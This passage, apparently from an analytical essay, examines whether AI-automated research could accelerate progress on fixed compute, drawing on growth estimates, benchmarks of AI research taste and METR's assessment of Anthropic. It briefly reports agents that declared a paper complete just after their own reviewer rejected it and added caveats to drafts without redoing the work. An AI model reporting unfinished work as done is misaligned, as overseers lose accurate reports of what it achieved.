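2. If compute has a weight of 0.67 and labour 0.33, total research effort grew at a rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. This reduces r to 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.
3. If AI takes over the research while the stock of chips stays fixed, only the labour part of research effort keeps growing. The effective return is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32, well below the 1 that acceleration requires.

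Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Cutting these estimates to a third, as in step 3, puts all of them below 1 as well. The same cut would reduce the earlier estimate of 1.4 for computer vision to just under 0.5.

The compute weight of 0.67 comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Ho and Whitfill averaged compute's simple 59% share with a figure of about 75%, which counts only research staff but includes their equity and a wider range of R&D compute. Using budget shares this way assumes that OpenAI divides its money efficiently. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's work doubted that AI companies do this. He guessed that 1% more researchers would help Anthropic about 2.5 times as much as 1% more chips, even though it seemed to spend over three times as much on chips as on researchers. If his guess is right, compute's weight is about 0.29. Companies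 may be unable to hire good people fast enough, in which case compute's share of their budgets would be larger than its importance to research.

The estimate of efficiency growth is just as uncertain. In a later essay on software progress, Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of two to 50. This includes gains from better data and from training after the main run. The table repeats Ho and Whitfill's calculation with other values:

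| Weight of compute | Effective return if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Effective return if efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (the reader's guess) | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| 0.45 (Greenblatt's rule) | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| 0.59 (salaries against research compute) | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 (their higher figure) | 0.23 | 0.48 |

So the conclusion holds for any of these weights if efficiency grows threefold a year, but not if it grows tenfold and compute's weight is below about half. Ho and Whitfill add that their estimate could also be too low because OpenAI uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth of research effort and raise r.

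The calculation also uses the Cobb–Douglas formula and assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If they do, the cut in step 3 is too large.

### Gains that grow with the size of the model

Ho and Whitfill divide the credit for better algorithms between researchers and experiments, but some of it may belong to the growth of training runs. Ho and others (2024) estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that produced this gain.

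The researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer parts one at a time with older equivalents. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the compute. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, which language researchers commonly used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for other inventions, including better data, brings the total to about 76 times, but 22,000 is still nearly 300 times as large.

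Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes. To reach an easy performance target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, but to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending the trend to the compute of 2023 models gives the following gains:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
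| A better balance between model size and amount of training text (the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022) | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

A 3,360-fold gain is about 11.7 doublings, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of them. The rest of the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained.

If this is right, measured algorithmic progress can continue even if nobody invents anything new. Suppose a company discovers the Transformer and then only makes its training runs bigger. Every year its models are further ahead of what an LSTM could do with the same compute, so efficiency appears to rise. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a current type of Transformer would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Dividing that 63% by the growth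 in the number of researchers would give a positive r, even though the researchers had found nothing new.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations per training run, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from the Transformer. Using a 13-month doubling time in Ho and Whitfill's calculation would lower their estimate of the effective return from 0.32 to about 0.2.

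This evidence relies on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations each, while the 2023 models used about 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, which would shrink the Transformer's lead.

They didn't test better training data in their own experiments, and it may be the main rival explanation. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI also notes that AI has recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than the Transformer's advantage at scale does. AI researchers might be able to keep improving data on fixed hardware, although the benefits of good data could depend on scale too.

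### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how many past improvements researchers could have found under a limit on compute. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and added up the compute reported for the experiments in the original papers. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 used almost no compute in total, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and didn't require training a whole model, though some of these still had to run on many chips at once.

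Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, later checks that an idea helps large models, and inventions that companies kept secret. But researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller tests or stopped bad ones sooner, so some of the innovations probably needed less compute than they used.

Among innovations that used significant computing, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. This rate falls between those implied by Whitfill and Wu's two assumptions. If useful experiments could stay the same size, their compute would not need to grow. If they had to keep up with the largest training runs, their compute should have grown about fourfold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. However, researchers may have run bigger experiments simply because they had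 more chips, so the growth doesn't measure how much compute they needed.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Barnett measures how much compute it took to find an idea, and Gundlach and colleagues measure how much the idea helped once models became large. Both can be right, because an idea can take little compute to find but far more to deliver its full benefit. The Transformer is the clearest example. By Barnett's count, its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. The training runs for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain used over 300 times as much compute.

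The studies point to different conclusions about what would happen if compute were fixed. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. The studies differ partly because Barnett gives each of his 36 innovations equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two changes. Half of Barnett's innovations could therefore account for nearly all the progress or very little of it, depending on which half.

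A shortage of compute can also hide a good idea, as the Chinchilla rule shows. An earlier rule, from 2020, recommended bigger models and less text, partly because it was based on experiments with small models. The two rules perform about equally well at the scale of those experiments, and their performance differs only in larger runs. A laboratory limited to small experiments would have had little reason to switch. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, describing the opposite problem, ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

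Past progress may overstate or understate how quickly an AI company could improve its algorithms by automating research on a fixed stock of chips. The company would lose the automatic gains that came from using old algorithms in ever larger runs. But Forethought points out that each increase in compute also makes new algorithms worth finding, and easier to recognise. For example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. If the company automated its research just after a large expansion of its data centres, it might find many improvements that had been useless or undetectable on smaller machines, though nobody knows how many.

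## Controlled tests of whether better judgement saves experiments

A researcher with good judgement learns more from the same chips, because fewer of her experiments test ideas that fail. Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate ideas, of which five work. If it tests them in random order, it needs about 17 tests on average to find the first one that works and about 84 to find all five. If a quarter of a researcher's picks succeed, she needs about four tests to find the first and about 20 to find all five. With five tests, she has a 76% chance of finding at least one idea that works, compared with 23% for random choice.

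This skill is part of research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run and to interpret their results. In the substitution formula, better taste has the same effect as extra chips, because the laboratory learns more from the compute it has. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.71 and equal weights, extra labour can speed up research by at most 5.7 times, assuming each experiment is as useful as before. If better taste doubles what the laboratory learns from each hour of computing, the limit also doubles, to about 11.

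Forecasters have mostly had to guess how much taste varies between people and how fast AI will improve at it. In the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the speed of progress after AI takes over all coding depends heavily on how fast AI's taste improves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that the figures for taste in such models have come from expert judgement. The survey Davidson cites also relies on expert judgement. Eight researchers guessed how fast a company made up of its best employees would progress, so their answers cover general ability as well as taste.

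### Predicting results in advance

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can tell which research ideas will work. The researchers took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and removed the results. The model had to pick the idea that had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks. To keep the model from recalling the answer, they tested it only on pairs in which at least one idea came out after June 2024, when the training data for its base model, GPT-4.1, ends. Its search tool could find only papers from before that date.

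GPT-4.1 was right about half the time without special training. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77% of the 1,585 test pairs.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 human experts to judge 45 pairs on language-model topics, with five experts voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 27, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because the researchers picked the best experts by their scores on the same pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Someone who had worked on a problem for months and seen the failed runs would probably do better.

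The most realistic test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, where each new idea had taken researchers about 100 hours to implement. The model was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12, although the model's test was slightly harder because it had to give the same answer whichever idea came first.

Suppose the laboratory uses a model with this accuracy to approve or reject each of its 100 ideas, and that the model is equally accurate on good and bad ideas.

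| Accuracy of the filter | Good ideas approved (of 5) | Bad ideas approved (of 95) | Tests per good idea found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 20 |
| 64% | 3.2 | 34 | 12 |
| 77% | 3.9 | 22 | 7 |
| 86% | 4.3 | 13 | 4 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2 |

Even a filter that is right 64% of the time saves about 40% of the tests. But most of the ideas it approves still fail, because bad ideas outnumber good ones by 19 to one. A filter would need to be about 86% accurate to match the researcher whose picks succeed a quarter of the time. The filter also rejects some good ideas, which could be a serious loss if one of them is as important as the Transformer.

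Later work shows that the skill doesn't require a large model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But they didn't split this test by date, so the models may have already seen some of the results. On newer results from outside language processing, neither GPT-5 nor any of their models reached 50%. Guessing scores about 25% here, because a model has to be right with the ideas in both orders. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, their best model scored 67.5%, well below the 77% of the specially trained GPT-4.1.

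### Predictions about new experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments so that AI models could not predict the results from memory. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, such as one on predicting taxi fares. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the score.

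The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in results. Accuracy varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation in a contest on spotting toxic comments but only 39% in one on identifying dog breeds.

If the gains from ideas follow a bell curve, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first will on average achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain, with both measured from the average idea. A laboratory choosing at random would have to test about 16 of 100 candidates to find one that good, but only about four of ten. Good predictions therefore save more experiments when there are many ideas to choose from, as there probably would be in a laboratory with thousands of AI researchers. With 100 candidates, matching the top choice of the weakest model, Kimi K3, would take only three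 or four random tests.

Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated the size of large changes, but so would any forecaster who allows for uncertainty. On their measure, a score of 1 means predictions as large as the real changes, and an ideally cautious forecaster who explained 49% of the variation would score 0.49. Opus 5.5 scored 0.61, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

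The set-up may have made prediction easier than in a laboratory. Half of the prompts asked for changes that would make the score worse, so that results would vary in both directions. Ideas would probably be harder to sort if researchers expected all of them to help.

The gains look smaller when agents choose which experiments to run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that could propose many more solutions than it could run. Having a language model pick the most promising ones raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. The score rose to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, so the pilots added to what it could work out by reasoning alone.

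Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six frontier models propose and rank 415 small experiments following up on seven recent papers. A separate system then tried to run all of them, whatever their rank, and AI auditors judged the results. The models' top-ranked experiments were the most valuable ones more often than random picks were, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than the experiments the models had proposed first. Perhaps a model uses most of its judgement when proposing experiments, and ranking them afterwards adds little.

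How well language models predict experiments seems to depend on what researchers have published. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models use a training run's settings to forecast how it will go. They do much better on ordinary loss curves than on failed runs or reinforcement learning rewards. Researchers write up failed runs and rewards less often, but AI companies have private records of both. A model with 2 billion parameters matched Claude Opus 5 on loss curves after training on fewer than 1,000 logged runs, so a company might be able to train a good predictor from its own logs.

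Such a predictor could also run on little compute. The one in *MLE-World* (2026) needs at most a thirteenth of the chip time of the large models it was compared with, which matters when predictions and experiments have to share the same chips.

### Taste measured in saved compute

Predicting scores is only part of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark tests whether a researcher can plan a series of experiments and learn from each result. It has eight secret tasks from AI research. In an example task they released but didn't use, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

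The researcher, human or AI, describes each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent carries it out on a single H100 chip. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time. Thinking doesn't count towards the chip time. If the human expert reaches a score after 40 hours of chip time and an AI model reaches it after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

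Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for human attempts. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

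Final scores have improved much more slowly. When scores are measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the best human attempts. Scores measured this way have doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

Diminishing returns can explain the difference. Late in a run, many hours of computing raise the score only slightly, so a researcher with a slightly better score may have saved a lot of compute. The compute multiplier is the right number for a growth equation that accounts for falling returns separately, but treating it as a measure of how much better the results are leads to expecting too much.

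The same study comes closest so far to directly testing whether thinking can replace experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 when set to think briefly, 0.97 at a medium setting and 1.29 at the maximum, all with the same chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The multiplier rose by a further factor of 1.38, and total costs rose by 53%. The interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be luck. In these runs, the model often wrote down a predicted result beforehand and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, which is how Davidson expects better researchers to save compute.

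AI models still have weaknesses that should lead them to waste experiments. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

Models are also improving only slowly at predicting scores on these tasks. They have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last) and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by about 2030. So better prediction of individual results probably doesn't explain most of the sudden rise in the multiplier.

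Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors. His parameters assumed that taste doubles about every eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, while the tests suggest it doubles every 4.6 points. This change raises the chance that improvements in taste alone would keep progress accelerating from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

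They call this a naive extrapolation. It extends a trend less than a year old by several years. It also assumes that AI is improving just as quickly at choosing which problems to work on, which the tasks don't measure. Finally, it assumes that the trend is the same for experiments on thousands of chips.

They made a similar calculation with Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-improvement. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, better taste makes algorithmic progress self-sustaining across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

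### Tasks with quick, cheap feedback

Some of the most impressive results come from tasks where testing takes almost no resources. Anthropic has asked successive models to speed up code that trains a small language model. In May 2025 its model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 the speedup was about 52 times.

This task is a favourable case for AI because the agent can change the code, run it and see how long it took. Even if 19 ideas in 20 fail, it can try all 20 and keep the one that works, so it needs persistence and programming skill more than good judgement about which ideas to try. The starting code must also have been very inefficient to leave room for a 52-fold gain. That gain is in the speed of the code, so we can infer little from it about how much faster a laboratory using this model would make discoveries.

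Agents have also done well on the NanoGPT speedrun, which is similar. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a Prime Intellect project whose agents beat its human baseline.

Like Prime Intellect's agents, the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested mostly reused known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of their solutions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a published part. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method and get it to improve results.

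Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to real research, where people often have to invent their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The human experts in the comparison could see their scores, so 0.54 understates how well Opus 5.0 would do on equal terms, and with so few tasks the fall isn't statistically significant. Still, if half of the measured taste depends on having a clear score, benchmark results will overstate what AI can do for a laboratory.

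### When agents have to judge for themselves

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without giving them a score to improve. In what they call shadow evaluations, an agent works on the main question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The two papers they used were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips.

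The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering, repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they gave up on these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

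Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues note that the authors objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, and hardly at all to how many experiments were run. So in these runs, judgement limited the research more than compute did.

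When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in a different way. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying one hypothesis after another, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It still hadn't run experiments large enough to support its conclusions.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Jaffe and Sherburn's, because the two tests required different decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn told every researcher to continue until the chip time ran out and, in the main tests, provided a score to improve. Their agents never had to decide whether a question was worth pursuing or whether an answer was good enough, which are the decisions that went wrong in the shadow evaluations.

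Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Stronger models are now available, too. Opus 4.8 has a multiplier of 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5. Nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation showing whether the newer models make the same mistakes.

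If these failures are typical, AI is further from replacing researchers than the benchmarks suggest. But the failures also suggest that AI's judgement could improve a lot, and that better judgement would bring gains even with a fixed stock of chips.

### Assigning compute at random

None of these tests shows how much a shortage of compute slows research, because everyone who attempts a task gets the same amount. Ho and Whitfill, whose correction for compute reduced the estimated returns to research, proposed three kinds of experiment in 2025 that would help:

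- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.
- Measure how much software progress comes from better training data, as opposed to better algorithms. They think an explosion would be less likely if data accounts for most of it.

The first trial would help establish compute's weight in the Cobb–Douglas formula. If some teams got ten times as much compute as others, they should progress about 1.9 times as fast if the weight is 0.29, 2.8 times as fast if it is 0.45, and 4.7 times as fast if it is 0.67. Those weights come, in order, from the reader who doubted that AI companies spend their money efficiently, from Greenblatt, and from Ho and Whitfill. The trial wouldn't have to be very precise to distinguish the highest weight from the lowest.

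A trial that also varied the amount of thinking could test how easily thinking replaces compute. Under Cobb–Douglas, doubling the thinking speeds up research by the same factor whether a team has many chips or few. If the elasticity of substitution is well below 1, extra thinking should help much less when chips are scarce.

No one seems to have published a trial that assigned research compute at random. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of old and new networks at several sizes is the second kind of experiment, but only at small scale. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results as if each run had stopped early, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any budget from ten to 40 hours. But the researchers had planned for 40 hours, and they might have chosen different experiments if they had known they would get only ten.

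A trial of 100 AI agent runs with random budgets would cost under $30,000, at $282 per run, whereas 100 human attempts would cost about $900,000. The agent trial would show how much compute matters to agents working on small models. Testing whether the result holds at the frontier would require repeating the trial with experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and only a few companies have enough chips to do that.

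## Evidence from inside AI companies

The companies that could run such a trial already keep records of their own research, and one of them, Anthropic, has let outsiders examine its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a period when Anthropic's AI tools, staff and computing power all grew, so the records are better evidence that the pace of research changed than of why it changed.

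### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal records. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, these records included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

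METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

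The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also looked for anything that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It saw no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data, and no strongly diminishing returns. This is the most direct evidence so far that Anthropic's progress isn't about to stall. But it doesn't show that experiments are plentiful, because a laboratory can have enough compute to keep improving even if ten times as much thinking would only speed it up threefold.

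Even the narrower finding is uncertain. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

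Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate also drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests two explanations but doesn't choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and 1.9 could still be right.

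Even if the scores are accurate, a slow baseline could also exaggerate the acceleration. METR says Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If its normal pace was 25% higher than in the period METR used, a 1.9-fold speed-up would shrink to 1.5-fold.

It's also possible that Anthropic made one big jump and then went back to its old pace. Suppose a company normally gains ten points a year and a single discovery adds another ten. Its progress doubles that year, but the next year's gain could return to ten. Mowshowitz says one could argue for this from the released models alone, with the jump at Claude Mythos. The scores of the unreleased models make it less likely. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, so there are now several scores after the jump instead of one or two, though they cover only a few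 months.

The restriction to well-specified tasks may matter more than these statistical problems. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, contrasts these tasks with "messy" ones that are harder to define. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at that messier kind of work. A company can therefore double its progress on the AECI while its models' research judgement improves much more slowly. METR also gives reasons why it might be underestimating the acceleration, including that automating more research tasks could speed up progress again.

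METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can therefore dispute the benchmark figures, but they have to trust METR on the rest of the case. METR says much of its most informative evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to combine it.

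### What Anthropic has told the public

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up have risen through 2026. In April it said it was well short of a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it described the speed-up as significant but still below a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

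METR thought the public report understated what was happening, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

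In September, Anthropic still said it saw no sustained doubling. It reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document published with that model, and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. A large part of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 may therefore be due to timing.

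In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic's safety policy defines this as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on its assessment or see the unredacted version.

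Her reading is reasonable, but the two comparisons aren't quite the same. METR compares the present pace with an average over 19 months that may have been slow, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. But the policy's threshold is easier to meet in another way, because it also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would release a report with its own analysis in the following weeks.

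### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its subjective guess for October 2026 is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

Interviewees gave several causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. They told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

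Tadepalli's objection, published in late November, is based on the point that researchers who try far more ideas probably also use far more experimental compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from experimental compute.

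Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experimental compute. If AI multiplies labour by K and Anthropic also multiplies its experimental compute by K, the pace rises by a factor of K. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Anthropic may not have been able to add that much compute. It has to buy chips for experiments or divert them from training and serving models, and both get harder the more chips it needs. If it increased experimental compute only by the square root of K, AI's share would be 57%. Nobody outside the company can tell which assumption is closer to the truth, because Anthropic hasn't published figures for its experimental compute.

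The distinction matters most for predicting progress with a fixed stock of chips. On Greenblatt's assumptions, capability grows 1.9 times as fast if algorithmic progress is about 2.35 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute both rose 2.35-fold, the extra labour alone would have made algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast and capability growth 1.4 times as fast. METR's finding is therefore compatible with extra labour alone having a real but much smaller effect.

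Tadepalli's argument also fits METR's failure to find a bottleneck. If Anthropic can keep giving its faster researchers more chips, a shortage of experiments won't show up in its records, even though experiments still limit what each researcher can achieve.

### What a doubling requires of researchers

If extra compute didn't help, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than it sped up the company. Cotra works backwards from the company's speedup to estimate the researchers'. Faster researchers don't enlarge the training runs, so algorithms have to improve at more than twice the old rate for capability to grow twice as fast. She puts that factor at about 2.5 to 3 on reasonable assumptions, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

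She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally for improving algorithms. On that assumption, the algorithmic speed-up is the square root of the labour uplift, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The result depends heavily on which METR figure one starts from. The table assumes that AI causes all the acceleration and that experimental compute grows as before. It uses Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs.

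| Capability speed-up | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Labour uplift if labour's exponent is 0.55 | Labour uplift if labour's exponent is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.45 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (AECI estimate) | 2.35 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgement) | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The speed-ups that wouldn't surprise METR therefore correspond to researchers working between 2 and 16 times as fast. If AI accounts for only 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the required uplift is about four.

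Cotra raises her figure because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips made up for ideas getting harder to find. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply a growing uplift to keep progress at the new speed. She thinks the uplift needed after several months at that speed may be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

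The growth equation gives a rough check on that step. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast, which doubles capability growth. The initial labour uplift is then 2.5 squared, or 6.25. After four months, algorithms are six months ahead of the old trend, which makes them about 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been. The table shows the uplift needed to sustain the new pace. It ignores duplicated work and assumes that staff and compute follow their old trends.

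| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if r is 1 | Uplift needed if r is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| After 4 months | 19 | 11 |
| After 12 months | about 170 | 32 |

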